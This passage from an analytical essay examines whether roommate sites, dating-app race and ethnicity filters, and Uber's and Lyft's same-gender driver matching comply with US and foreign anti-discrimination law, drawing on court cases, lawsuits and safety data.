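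The judges admitted that the broader reading was plausible and that they would normally consider adopting it, since courts read civil rights laws generously. They decided against it because of the constitutional right of intimate association, which is the freedom to enter into close personal relationships, or stay out of them, without undue state interference. Whether a relationship qualifies depends on its size, its purpose, how selective people are about it, and whether they exclude others from its critical aspects. The Supreme Court developed these factors in cases about the Jaycees and the Rotary clubs, which both lost because they were too large and open to refuse women on this ground. Roommates qualify easily because people have few of them, choose them carefully, and sleep while they are in the house.

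The court gave the example of an Orthodox Jew who wants a roommate with the same dietary rules, so that nobody warms non-kosher food in his microwave. It also mentioned a woman who advertised on her church's bulletin board for a "female christian roommate". The housing department dismissed a complaint against her in 2010, citing constitutional considerations.

The court interpreted the Act to avoid a serious constitutional problem, as judges do when a statute has another reasonable reading. It did not hold that the Constitution protects every choice of roommate. Roommate.com had no right of intimate association itself, but it could raise its users' rights. Because the users' choices did not violate the Act, helping them make those choices did not violate it either.

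A roommate service may therefore ask for these answers, store them and match on them without breaking the Fair Housing Act, at least in the western states. The ruling is less secure on California law and on race. The panel read California's housing law the same way, but Judge Ikuta dissented on this because that law expressly allows people who share a home to advertise for one sex and makes no such allowance for race. In 1998 the state's own civil rights commission had ruled against two roommates who turned down a third because she was Black. California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute. Roommate.com never asked about race, and the panel did not consider Section 1981 or its companion law on property, Section 1982.

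The system also has to distinguish roommate searches from other housing transactions. The Act applies if the service asks the same question about children on behalf of a landlord who lives elsewhere and is renting out an empty apartment. It also applies to helping someone buy a home, so a property assistant that steers buyers can't use this ruling as a defense.

An aide's relationship with a client is also fairly intimate by the court's factors, because the aide enters the client's home and sees her undressed. A client who wants a white aide might therefore claim the same freedom to choose that roommates have. But the agency employs the aide and decides where she works, and her income depends on those decisions. A roommate website only introduces people, who then choose each other. A client who finds and hires a single aide herself is closer to the roommates' position, and Title VII does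 not cover her.

### Small buildings and shared kitchens

Congress made a separate exception for small landlords. *Effective dates of certain prohibitions*, a section of the U.S. Code, exempts rooms and units in a building for no more than four families if the owner lives there. People often call this the "Mrs. Murphy" exemption, after an imaginary widow who takes in lodgers. But courts read such exemptions strictly, according to Loyola University New Orleans' *Exempted Dwellings*, and an exempt landlord may still be liable for racial discrimination under Sections 1981 and 1982.

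The Act's ban on discriminatory advertising still applies to exempt owners. An owner who lives in one flat of a three-flat house may reject a tenant because of the tenant's religion, but may not advertise that preference. Lee County's *What Housing is Covered?* gives "Christians preferred" as an example of wording an exempt owner can't use in an advertisement. As in *Feryn*, the announcement itself can deter applicants.

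The Fair Housing Act's advertising ban covers any "notice, statement, or advertisement" about a rental, so a platform that asks owners to tick their preferred religion may break the law even when the owner could lawfully act on the answer. Fair housing organizations made a similar argument about Roommate.com's questions, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a site has no immunity for inducing people to express illegal preferences. A filter that learned an owner's preference from past refusals might satisfy the ban because it needs no statement, but it would do more to keep tenants out than a notice would, since they would never be shown the flat.

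Another exemption covers owners who sell or let a single-family house, provided they own no more than three. They lose it if they use a broker or anyone else in the business of selling or renting dwellings. That category includes anyone who has provided rental services as an agent in two or more transactions in the past year. A platform that arranges lettings would probably qualify, so an owner who could lawfully discriminate when letting a house without help may lose the exemption by using the platform.

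Airbnb gives its hosts less freedom to choose guests than American law gives people to choose roommates. Airbnb's *Nondiscrimination Policy*, last updated in March 2026, bars hosts from turning guests away for any of fourteen characteristics, including race, religion, gender and caste. A host who shares a space such as a bathroom or kitchen with guests may limit the home to guests of the host's own gender, so a man can't accept only women. Hosts must respect guests' stated gender. Anyone who offers a service or an experience for one gender needs Airbnb's prior approval and a reason such as safety or privacy.

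The policy has no similar exception for religion, even for hosts who share their kitchens. The Orthodox host can't ask for Jewish guests, but he can tell guests that the kitchen is kosher and let them decide whether to book, because Airbnb lets hosts give accurate information about their homes. His preference is then about how guests behave, so a Muslim or atheist who is willing to follow his dietary rules can still stay. This solution would suit many roommate services too, though a shared faith may matter more to someone choosing a roommate for a year than to someone letting a room for a weekend.

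### Do dating apps only carry out their users' wishes?

Privacy matters even more when people choose a partner. Nobody is entitled to another person's affection, and a law that made people justify whom they date would require officials to examine their desires. A match also needs both people's consent, so a person who is filtered out loses a chance with someone who would probably have said no, whereas a worker filtered out of a shift loses pay.

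*Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft and colleagues, 2018) argues for changing dating apps while accepting that users should decide for themselves. It disputes the idea that apps merely serve desires that people already have. *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018) summarizes the evidence. OkCupid once told pairs whom its algorithm considered bad matches that they were highly compatible, and those users became more likely to have successful exchanges. People who receive a message from someone of another race also become more likely to take part in interracial exchanges, and a race filter prevents that first message.

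Hutson and colleagues suggest that apps let people describe themselves in terms other than race. They mention 9Monsters, a Japanese gay app that sorts its users into nine kinds of fictional monster. This may draw attention away from race, but the monsters correspond to height and weight, so the app still sorts people by physical traits.

Ma and Gajos (2022), in *Not Just a Preference*, tested how much an app's layout affects people's choices. They showed 1,907 online volunteers fictional profiles of Asian, Black and white people, with computer-generated faces that other people had rated about equally attractive. The profiles included answers to questions such as whether the person liked camping, and participants had said beforehand which answers they wanted. On a standard swipe screen, which shows the photo first, participants favored white profiles over equally suitable Black ones, even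 if they said afterwards that race had not been an important factor. On a scale from −1 (always choosing only the Black profile of a pair) to 1 (always choosing only the white one), their average was 0.043. When the answers came first and the photo last, it fell to 0.012.

The effects are small, and the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, because its breakdown of the individual choices implies a gap of about 0.10 on the swipe screen. More than half of the participants had never used a dating site, and none could expect a date. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that changing the layout can bring people's choices closer to what they say they want.

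It is harder to say whether such changes would alter who ends up with whom. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph, 2021) simulates a dating site that starts with 300 users of two races and adds four every day. The users search, exchange messages and sometimes form lasting couples, and their preferences change as they meet people. Several of the interventions Hutson and colleagues discussed reduced same-race pairing, by up to 10 percent. The size of the effect depended on assumptions about society, such as how strongly people's norms outside the site favored their own race. The interventions that worked also tended to conflict with the company's interest in profit. A simulation can't show what real users would do, but this one gives no reason to expect a large effect from redesign alone.

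In *Sexual Racism* (2015), the political theorist Sonu Bedi argues that racial preferences in intimate life are a matter of justice when they reinforce a racial hierarchy. This moral argument does not depend on the size of the effect. One objection is that people also prefer attractive partners, and nobody calls that unjust. Ma and Gajos, who defend a similar view, reply that laws and institutions have segregated people by race but not by looks. They cite a study of gay men in which 97 percent of the Asian men, 90 percent of the Latino men and 88 percent of the Black men stated a preference for white men. It is hard to explain such a uniform pattern by individual taste.

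On this view, a Black woman who looks for a Black partner does nothing wrong, because her preference does not support the hierarchy and may help her avoid racism. The view implies that only some users of a race filter act wrongly. This gives a company a reason to worry about offering the filter, but it does not settle what to do about the users whom the filter helps.

### Filters removed, kept and added

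In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the gay dating app Grindr announced that it would remove its ethnicity filter. "Racism has no place in our community," the company told Business Insider. The rival app Scruff made a similar pledge, according to the South China Morning Post. Inverse's *Grindr said it wouldn't allow filtering by ethnicity but still does* reported that Grindr still had the filter five updates later and that the company would soon remove it. At least one Grindr user has since asked for the filter back, arguing in *Ethnicity filter back* that without it people have to block others one by one.

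Match Group, the largest dating company, kept the ethnicity filter on Hinge, though its app Tinder had none. A spokeswoman said minorities had often asked for such filters because they would otherwise not find each other, and that nearly half of East Asian users on one of its apps set ethnic preferences, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). Hinge still offers the filter in 2026. It says it created the option after requests from Black users looking for "Black Love" and from South Asian users who wanted partners with the same traditional values, and that removing it would "disempower" them.

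Bumble has since added ethnicity preferences in the United States and Canada. According to Bumble's *Setting your ethnicity preferences*, the app tries to show people of the chosen ethnicities first, but users may still see others. Bumble says its definition of ethnicity includes race and cultural identity. Large companies therefore still disagree about these filters after the removals of 2020, and American law has left the decision to them. States can act when an app itself refuses to serve people. In 2008, for example, New Jersey reached a settlement under which eHarmony agreed to offer same-sex matching. No comparable action has made the apps stop users from choosing by race.

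### Must the company build the filter?

A user's freedom to choose her partner does not oblige a company to sort people for her. The right of intimate association limits what the state may do. If an app drops its race filter, its users can still read profiles, look at photos and turn down anyone they choose. In *Chaney*, the Seventh Circuit similarly distinguished a resident's own choice of aide from the nursing home's assignment of its staff.

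The best argument for letting users filter by background is that, without a filter, the freedom to choose a partner by background is much less useful to people from small groups. Suppose an app shows each user 20 profiles a day, drawn at random from suitable partners. If 5 percent of those partners share a woman's background, she sees an average of one such profile a day, and with a filter she could see 20. Removing the filter would therefore leave her with 19 fewer, while a user whose group makes up 70 percent would still see 14 and lose only six.

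But the majority can use the same filter. If everyone in the 70 percent group filters for their own ethnicity, 70 percent of users no longer see anyone from the 5 percent group. An app could avoid this by giving the filter only to minority users, but then it would be treating its customers differently by race, which carries legal risks and would be hard to explain to them.

A less drastic solution is to let people search by what others have chosen to say about themselves, such as the languages they speak, the festivals they keep or a wish to marry within their community. This serves much of the purpose that Hinge describes, but not all of it. A Black user may want a partner who has also faced racism, and searching by language or religion may not find one. For such users, a soft preference like Bumble's is a reasonable compromise. A hard filter needs a stronger justification because it removes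 people the user might have liked.

Users of the filter could object that a company should not try to correct their desires. The OkCupid experiment supports this objection, because it worked by telling people something false. An app that can mislead users into liking each other could do so for worse reasons than integration. This is a good argument against deception and hidden ranking, but a weak one against openly removing a filter. An app has to show profiles in some order, and a company that leaves race out of that order is not telling users whom to choose.

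Inferring a user's racial preference is the hardest practice to defend. In 2016 a BuzzFeed reporter found that Coffee Meets Bagel showed users only people of their own race even when they said they had no preference. A system can produce this result without asking about race. *Dating through the Filters* argues that dating apps probably use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people who behaved similarly. If users who liked the same profiles as a new user also passed over Black people, the software may stop showing Black people to the new user.

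Swipes can show a user's racial preferences more accurately than her answers do. People may say that race does not matter because it sounds better, and an app that relies on their answers may show them profiles they will reject. Ma and Gajos found that many people who said race was unimportant chose as if it mattered a little. This tendency was weaker when the photo came last, so the preferences inferred from swipes may partly reflect the screen's layout. The user has not asked for that effect and can't easily correct it. To respect her choice, an app can treat "no preference" as an answer, and then check whether the people it shows her are as racially mixed as the suitable people nearby.

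## Is same-gender matching in ride-hailing lawful?

A ride-hailing trip resembles both a care visit and a shared flat because the passenger is alone in a small space with a stranger who is working. Uber and Lyft both let women request women drivers. Men have sued both companies over this in California, where a very broad law bans sex discrimination by businesses. No court has yet decided whether the features are lawful.

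### What women can ask for

Uber's Women Preferences feature lets a woman choose "Women Drivers" when she orders a ride, reserve a woman driver up to 90 days ahead, or make women drivers her default for ordinary trips. Teenagers of any gender can also request a woman driver. A woman who uses the option may bring guests, but the driver can cancel if one of them is a man.

Women who drive for Uber can turn on a setting that, according to Axios' *Uber expands women-only ride option nationwide* (2026), lets them receive requests only from women, even at peak hours. Uber itself promises only a better chance of women passengers. But it also warns drivers that they may get fewer trips, and that if no nearby request fits, they can wait or turn the setting off. The setting is therefore in effect a hard filter, because it can leave a driver waiting while men nearby are requesting rides.

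Lyft's version, Women+ Connect, gives priority to matches between women and nonbinary riders and drivers who opt in. A driver who has turned it on is still matched with men if no woman or nonbinary rider is nearby, because it is "a preference feature, not a guarantee" (Lyft, 2023). Whether a rider gets such a match depends on how close the drivers are and how many other women and nonbinary riders are making requests, according to Itson (2025), in *Lyft Women+ Connect now available in Birmingham*.

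Too few women drive for either company to promise a match. Women made up 23 percent of Lyft's drivers in 2023 and nearly half of its riders. Women who drive seem to like the feature. By February 2024, 67 percent of eligible drivers had opted in, and they kept it on 99 percent of the time, according to Lyft (2024).

Lyft introduced its matching option in five American cities in September 2023 and extended it nationwide five months later. Uber had offered a setting for women drivers in Saudi Arabia since 2019, soon after the country allowed women to drive, but began its American pilots only in August 2025. The pilots reached 60 cities by the end of that year, and Uber launched the option nationwide on March 9, 2026. By then women drivers could use their setting in more than 40 countries, but riders could ask for a woman in only seven, according to Uber. Canadian riders got the option in November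 2026. They could reserve a woman driver in participating cities but request one on demand only in some areas (Blake, 2026, *Uber Canada Lets Riders Choose Women Drivers, Adds Live Video for Teens*).

### Who counts as a woman?

In the United States, only people whose Uber account lists their gender as "Woman" can use Women Preferences. This includes transgender women who have listed it and excludes nonbinary people. Uber checks drivers' gender against their identification but only guesses at riders' gender. This makes sense, since a man registered as a woman driver would defeat the option's purpose for every passenger it matched with him.

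Lyft asks users to choose from woman, man, nonbinary and "prefer not to say". A Lifehacker writer found that Lyft had already filled in a gender and turned on the matching feature. Lyft says it may suspend or deactivate the accounts of users who submit false information.

Uber's rules also differ between countries. In Canada, nonbinary riders can ask for a woman driver, and nonbinary drivers have been able to choose women riders since 2023. In Australia, the driver setting is also open to nonbinary people, but Uber says drivers who want to change their registered gender to gain access must sign a declaration. In Brazil, Uber says people can register a gender that differs from their official documents, and drivers confirm it in a formal electronic statement. The strictest version is "Uber by Women" in Warsaw and Krakow, which men cannot use even when accompanying a woman.

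These definitions also determine who has grounds to complain. California's law treats gender identity as part of sex, so a nonbinary driver who loses trips to women drivers under Uber's American rule could bring much the same claim as a man. Lyft's wider definition avoids the nonbinary driver's claim, but men could still bring theirs.

### The male drivers' complaints

U.S. federal law gives these men little protection. Title VII protects employees, but California voters classified app-based drivers as independent contractors in 2020 by approving Proposition 22. The federal law on public accommodations, which covers businesses such as hotels and restaurants, does not list sex as a protected trait, as von Spakovsky and Perry (2025) acknowledge in *Uber's New "Women Preferences" Program Violates Civil Rights Law*. Whether a ride app may match by sex therefore depends largely on state law.

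The relevant law in California is the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles all people, "no matter what their sex", race or religion, to full and equal services in every kind of business. California's courts have applied it even to well-meant discrimination and to discrimination against majorities, and have struck down discounts for women.

In November 2025 two men who drive for Uber sued the company under this Act, and others brought a nearly identical case against Lyft. Andre Almond, of Los Angeles, had given more than 3,300 rides and had a rating of 4.98 out of 5. Hans Ruud, of the San Francisco area, had given more than 13,700 and had a perfect rating. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act*, Almond and Ruud (2025) argue that when a woman requests a ride, Uber gives priority to women drivers instead of choosing on neutral grounds. They argue that discrimination,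 usually difficult to prove, is not difficult to prove here because Uber advertises the practice.

The drivers claim three kinds of harm. They say men lose income because they receive fewer and different rides. They also say the feature reinforces the stereotype that men are more dangerous than women, which they consider especially unfair to men with long, spotless records. Finally, they argue that being treated differently because of one's sex injures a person's dignity, even when it causes no loss of income.

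The drivers overstate the first harm. They argue that because about half of Uber's riders are women, women drivers have access to all passengers and men to only half. That would be true only if every woman rider insisted on a woman driver. If one in ten did, men could still drive 95 percent of passengers. But the men do not need to prove any loss, because the Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each offense. Almond and Ruud estimate that more than 80,000 men could belong to the class they want to represent. Uber would owe a class of that size at least $320 million.

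Von Spakovsky and Perry, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, compare same-gender matching to the way taxi drivers used to speed past Black people trying to hail them. They accept that a passenger may avoid a driver because of his sex, but argue that a company may not sort drivers by sex for her. The Seventh Circuit drew a similar distinction in *Chaney*.

### What the companies could answer

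Proposition 22 protects drivers from discrimination only if a company refuses to contract with them, ends their contract or removes them from its network. In Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women’s Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim* (2026), Elizabeth Tippett, a law professor at the University of Oregon, expected Uber and Lyft to argue that a matching feature does none of these things. The men suing could reply that withholding trips from a driver amounts to refusing to contract with him for those trips.

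This reply is stronger against a hard filter than against a soft preference. On either platform, though, a male driver keeps his account and most of his potential passengers, so a court might well find that the company has not refused to contract with him. Male drivers would then have to rely on the Unruh Act's general wording. Its main section gives people a right to a business's services, which describes a passenger better than a driver. A companion section also bars businesses from discriminating against people they deal with in other ways, which fits drivers better.

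The main defense would be safety. The Act's text has no exception for a feature like this, but according to the lawyers, a business may justify treating men and women differently if it has a compelling reason that the law recognizes. It would also have to show that matching by sex is the "least restrictive" way to protect women. Tippett mentioned background checks and complaint systems as nondiscriminatory alternatives. The companies could respond with data on when and where assaults happen, for instance on trips from bars, and argue that these measures have not been enough. The defense would also depend heavily on whether matching itself reduces assaults, which is a separate empirical question.

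Safety is a more serious reason than any Pan Am or Southwest gave for hiring only women. A woman who asks for a woman driver may be trying to avoid a crime, while passengers on those airlines wanted pleasant company. The privacy cases about bathing and nursing support the companies less, because passengers don't undress during a ride.

The companies' descriptions of their features also fit the safety defense badly. When Uber launched nationwide, it said that women had "asked for more choice" and that it had built what they asked for. Customer wishes of this kind would not excuse discrimination under Title VII, and nothing in the Unruh Act suggests that it is more lenient. Courthouse News' *Ride-hailing companies sued over gender preference programs* (2025) reported that both companies also emphasize that they offer a preference, not a guarantee. This helps to show that the restriction is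 mild, but a man who loses a fare because of such a preference still loses it because of his sex.

The requirement to use the least restrictive means would probably make it harder for Uber to defend a default that applies to every trip than a request for a single trip. A woman who asks for a woman driver after midnight has an obvious safety reason, and her request affects one trip. With a default that applies day and night, the same number of women drivers must cover many more requests, including some from passengers who would not have asked each time. That could leave no woman driver free for a passenger who is frightened.

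### A dismissal that decided nothing

The court did not rule on these questions. In May 2026 Judge Jeffrey Ross of the San Francisco Superior Court granted both companies' motions to compel arbitration, which sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The drivers said this left them unable to seek relief for the whole class. They then asked the judge to dismiss their cases without prejudice, and he agreed, according to Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026).

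A dismissal without prejudice does not prevent someone from bringing the claim again. Uber and Lyft defeated an attempt to bring thousands of claims together in court, but they did not obtain a ruling that their features comply with the Unruh Act. The headline of Gilbert (2026), *Uber and Lyft defeat male drivers’ reverse discrimination class action*, is accurate about the class action but easy to misread as reporting such a ruling.

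The question could now stay open for years. A driver can take his own claim to arbitration, but an award of a few thousand dollars would not bind the company in other drivers' cases, and the public might never learn of it. A state agency could still take the question to court, because it can sue in its own name and never signed the drivers' arbitration agreements.

*Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say* (Kim, 2026) reports that male passengers filed a separate proposed class action in a California state court on April 6, 2026. They argue that Uber discriminates against male riders by giving women priority for women drivers. Their case is simpler than the drivers' in one respect, because they are customers and the Act plainly covers customers. Uber sells women a service that it does not sell to men. It also hides male passengers from every woman driver who has turned on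 her setting, though with so few women driving, this may rarely lengthen a man's wait. The riders would still have to overcome the safety defense and any arbitration clause in the terms they accepted.

### Sued for not offering it

While men were suing Uber over matching women with women, the company also faced lawsuits from women for failing to do so. These passengers report that their drivers sexually assaulted them, and argue that Uber knew about the danger and did too little. By November 2025, more than a thousand of their cases were before Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco. He uses a few test trials, known as bellwethers, to help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

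Some of the women argue that Uber's app was a defective product because it did not let passengers choose a driver of their own gender. In July 2025 Breyer allowed this claim to proceed, comparing gender matching to the parental controls that are part of other apps' design, according to Top Class Actions (2025). He dismissed a similar claim about Safe Ride Matching, an internal tool that could block risky pairings of drivers and passengers, because he thought it concerned Uber's service and not a product. This split, which Stempel also reported, is strange from an engineering point of view, since both features change which driver the same dispatch system sends. The ruling let the women try to prove their claim but did not establish that Uber had a duty to offer gender matching.

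No jury in the reported trials has held Uber liable for failing to offer same-gender matching. In September 2025, in the first case to reach a verdict, a San Francisco jury found that Uber was negligent about safety in 2016, but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the harm to the passenger. The next verdict came in Phoenix in February 2026, when a federal jury awarded Jaylynn Dean $8.5 million. She had faulted Uber for lacking measures such as dashboard cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026). Her lawyers also argued that the app was defective because it neither required cameras nor let women request women drivers. The jury rejected the negligence and design claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits*.

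Dean won because the jury considered the driver Uber's "apparent agent", meaning Uber had led her to see him as its representative. One of her lawyers told the Associated Press that Uber spends billions of dollars to make passengers feel they are riding with Uber (Fortune, 2026). The company said it would appeal. In a ruling reported that April, Breyer gave passengers another basis for holding Uber liable. He held that Uber is a common carrier, a business that transports the public and has a special duty to keep passengers safe. Uber cannot escape this duty by hiring contractors (Top Class Actions, 2026). By October passengers had won the last two federal trials, according to *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) from Consumer Notice, a site that offers readers free case reviews. Uber settled the third scheduled case just before opening statements (Law360,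 *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*).

Sara Lewenstein, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that she doesn't think Uber can be both negligent for lacking gender matching and guilty of discrimination for introducing it. She is right if both claims concern the same feature in California at the same time, because a court would be unlikely to find a company negligent for not taking a precaution that the law forbade.

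But the two groups can both win in other ways. If a court decided that cameras protect women as well as matching does, matching would not be the least restrictive means, and the men would have a good case. The women could then argue that Uber was negligent for not requiring cameras. Claims based on apparent agency or the duties of a carrier don't depend on which features the app had, so a victory for the men would not weaken those claims for a passenger like Dean. The two groups' claims may also arise under different laws. The Unruh Act applies in California, and a jury in another state could find that Uber should have offered matching there.

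The conflict is harder for Uber than for either group of plaintiffs. To defend the feature against the men's claims, Uber would have to prove that women face a serious danger from male drivers and that matching reduces it. Women assaulted by drivers before the launch could use the same evidence to argue that Uber should have acted sooner. If Uber instead presents matching as offering comfort and choice, it protects itself against the women's claims but weakens its defense against the men's. Uber foresaw part of this problem in a 2024 internal document, which Almond and Ruud quote from press coverage of a trial. It warned that an American launch could lead people to ask whether the feature was needed "because Uber is not safe for women".

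### Countries with exemptions

Almond and Ruud also cite a September 2022 memo explaining why Uber first offered the feature only abroad. According to the memo, other countries had a "government process" through which a company could request an exemption from discrimination law. Some countries do have such a process, while others write the exception into the law and leave the company to judge whether it qualifies.

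Australia's Sex Discrimination Act permits special measures to achieve real equality between men and women, and a business can also ask the Australian Human Rights Commission for a temporary exemption of up to five years. In Canada much depends on the province. Ontario's Human Rights Code allows programs that relieve hardship or economic disadvantage, and a company may ask the province's human rights commission to confirm that its program qualifies. Uber introduced its Canadian driver setting in three Ontario cities, and the title of its announcement, *Unlocking economic opportunities for women and non-binary drivers* (2023), fits the Code's wording on economic disadvantage well. A program to bring more women into driving is easier to defend on this ground than an option for passengers, which would have to be justified by the hardship women face when they travel.

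Britain's Equality Act lets a business offer a single-sex service if it meets one of several conditions and the restriction is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. One condition is that the business also offers the service to men and women together, but the joint service alone would not be effective enough. A women's option inside an ordinary ride app could plausibly meet this condition if women would otherwise avoid traveling at night. EU law on goods and services has a similar but shorter exception, which requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

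These European exceptions concern who may receive a service, so they are a better defence against the male riders' complaint than against the male drivers', which is about losing work. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers are workers, so a man driving in London could invoke employment law, unlike a driver in California. The company would then have to show that being a woman is an occupational requirement for those particular trips and that applying it is proportionate.

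The British single-sex exception would also affect whom a company could count as a woman, because the UK Supreme Court held in 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. A company relying on the exception could not simply copy Uber's American rule, which uses the gender on the account, or Lyft's, which includes nonbinary people.

An official exemption has practical advantages over a lawsuit. The company must explain its reasons before it launches the feature, men can object, and the regulator can set conditions, such as a time limit or a requirement to report how many trips each group receives. California has no comparable procedure for this feature, so Uber had to launch it and wait for someone to sue.

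### India's requirement to offer a choice

India has gone further and required ride-hailing companies, which it calls aggregators, to offer the option. In December 2025, the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Amendment in Clause 14 and 15 of Motor Vehicles Aggregators Guidelines, 2025* changed the national guidelines so that every app must let a passenger choose a driver of the same gender "where available". The amendment specifically mentions women who want women drivers, but it gives men the same choice.

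The words "where available" mean that the app must offer the option but need not guarantee a match. A company with almost no women drivers could comply and still leave most women without a match. The clause also sets no method for determining anyone's gender, so companies must choose their own, and Uber and Lyft have chosen very different ones.

Letting men choose too removes the inequality between passengers that the Californian riders complain about. It also lets a man who thinks women drive badly refuse them, although the safety argument for his request is much weaker than for a woman's. Female drivers can then lose fares because of their sex, which does not happen under Women Preferences or Women+ Connect. Their overall gain or loss will depend on how many women and how many men use the option.

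Treating passengers equally does not solve the problem for drivers. Under India's rule, the app uses a driver's sex to decide which trips to offer him, and would even if men and women used the option equally often. The Parker Group's telephone campaign also treated Black and white callers symmetrically, but the court found it unlawful.

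## Does same-gender matching make people safer, and who bears the cost?

Uber's strongest defense against the men who sued it in California would be that matching women with women prevents assaults. Uber has tested this, but only an outline of the result is public. The most detailed public studies are of women-only train cars in Rio de Janeiro and Mexico City. Nobody loses work because of those cars, whereas male drivers can lose work when a ride-hailing company matches by gender, and a simple calculation shows how much.

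### What Uber counts

In its safety reports, Uber counted 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault on American trips from 2017 to 2022, but that number covers only five of the 21 categories that Uber tracks. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation, found from court records that 400,181 trips in those six years led to a report of sexual assault or misconduct, almost one every eight minutes.

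Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (2025) that most of these reports concerned behavior such as flirting, staring or inappropriate remarks. She said that the company had not audited most of them and that some people make false reports to get a refund. She told Steel that about 75 percent were "less serious". The rest come to about 100,000 reports, eight times the number in Uber's safety reports.

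Americans took 6.3 billion Uber trips in that period. About one trip in 16,000 led to a report of any kind, and about one in 500,000 led to a report in the five published categories. The true rates are probably higher, because many victims tell nobody. Uber employees say victims stay silent out of fear and shame, and because many drivers learn where their passengers live.

Women made 89 percent of the rape reports in Uber's first safety report, according to Fortune (2019), and Tech Brew (2026) gives the same share for the latest one. In the internal documents that Steel read, a typical attack happens late at night on a weekend after a pickup near a bar, and the offender is a man, either the driver or the passenger, with earlier complaints and low ratings. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found 40 sexual assaults with a ride-hailing driver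 as the suspect and 11 with a driver as the victim in Los Angeles police data for 2021 to 2023. The count probably misses some cases, because officers did not have to record whether an assault involved ride-hailing.

According to Nilles, reports of serious sexual assault fell by 44 percent between 2017 and 2022. Same-gender matching can't explain the fall, because neither Lyft nor Uber offered it to American passengers until later. The pandemic may explain part of it. Demand for Uber rides dropped by 80 percent, and Fortune (2022) reported that Uber mentioned this as a possible reason for the lower rate of assault reports in 2019 and 2020.

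Figures from after 2022 would be more useful, but as of June 2026 the ride-hailing companies had not published their assault counts for 2023 to 2025 (GAO). California's regulator has safety reports from both companies and voted in August 2025 to release them, but had not done so ten months later (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't*). In October 2026 a San Francisco transportation official asked for them again (Rosenfeld, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

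### An experiment without published figures

Uber did experiment with assigning women drivers to women passengers. It found that this made rides "much safer for both", according to Steel.

The finding deserves some weight because Uber produced it for its own use while it was reluctant to launch the option in the United States. But Steel gives no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell how many trips the experiment covered, whether Uber assigned drivers at random, or which kinds of incident became rarer.

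Random assignment matters because matched and unmatched trips differ in other ways. According to an internal Uber document, some women avoid driving at certain hours because they feel unsafe, so trips with women drivers could have fewer assaults simply because they take place at safer times. But if passengers ask for a woman mainly when they are leaving a bar at night, matched trips will look more dangerous because of their timing.

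Rare events also require a very large trial. Suppose matching halves the risk, and Uber wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. At the average rates for 2017 to 2022, it would need about 23 million trips per group if it counted only the five published categories. If it counted every report, about 700,000 trips per group would be enough, though many of these would concern remarks rather than assaults. Uber completes more than a billion trips a month worldwide, so it could run either trial.

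### How much could matching prevent?

Even if women drivers never assaulted anyone, the option could protect only some passengers, because too few women drive. Uber's product chief testified at a trial that women make up close to half of riders but only 15 to 20 percent of drivers, according to *Rideshare Safety in Question as Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Trial Continues*, an account by the law firm Carlson Attorneys.

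In a hypothetical set of 100 trips, women are the passengers on 50 and the drivers on 20. If the app ignores sex, women drive 10 of the 50 female passengers and men drive the other 40. If women drivers carry only women, men still drive 30. Matching can therefore reduce the number of trips that pair a female passenger with a male driver by at most a quarter, unless more women start driving. It also makes some women less likely to get a woman driver. If 20 female passengers ask for women and get them, the other 30 all get men, whereas six of those 30 would otherwise have had a woman.

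Women drivers can gain more. Full matching reduces the number of men among their 20 passengers from 10 to zero. It may also attract more women to the job, since Uber's documents list safety among the main reasons women decide not to drive for the company. Over time, this could ease the shortage of women drivers that limits how many riders can use the option.

The app could also prevent more than a quarter of assaults if it matched its few women drivers with the passengers at greatest risk. Uber already estimates risk for other purposes. Its Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch tool scores each possible pair of driver and passenger from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of sexual assault, according to Courthouse News. The tool grew out of a model with 43 predictors, such as earlier feedback about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup.

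In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, the tool "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults", according to an internal report that Steel quotes. That figure alone does not show how useful the tool was, since flagging 15 percent of all trips at random would do as well. Nilles says the tool has reduced the rate of assault and misconduct reports by 10 percent since its launch. It also lets risky trips go ahead, such as Jaylynn Dean's in Phoenix, which had a score of 0.81, above the area's late-night average.

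Complaints are another strong warning sign. In 2017, Uber's data scientists found that incidents were 12 times more likely if passengers had already reported the driver for sexual misconduct, according to The Star's *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* (2025). Removing such drivers doesn't take work from other men, but it can't protect the first passenger a driver assaults, whereas matching could. Cameras might protect her too. According to an internal presentation from 2017, they would make misconduct less likely, but Uber decided not to require them, partly because it did not want to treat its drivers as employees. To know whether matching is worth the work it takes from male drivers, Uber would have to measure how much safer it makes passengers when these other precautions are already in place.

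### Women's cars in Rio de Janeiro

A 2006 law requires Rio de Janeiro's trains to reserve one car for women during rush hours. Kondylis, Legovini and colleagues (2019) tested the effect in *Demand for “Safe Spaces”*, which followed 357 women who regularly used the SuperVia, a suburban network that carries about 700,000 passengers a day. The women earned money for each ride they reported on through a phone app, about 22,000 rides in total. The recruitment material mentioned neither harassment nor the women's car.

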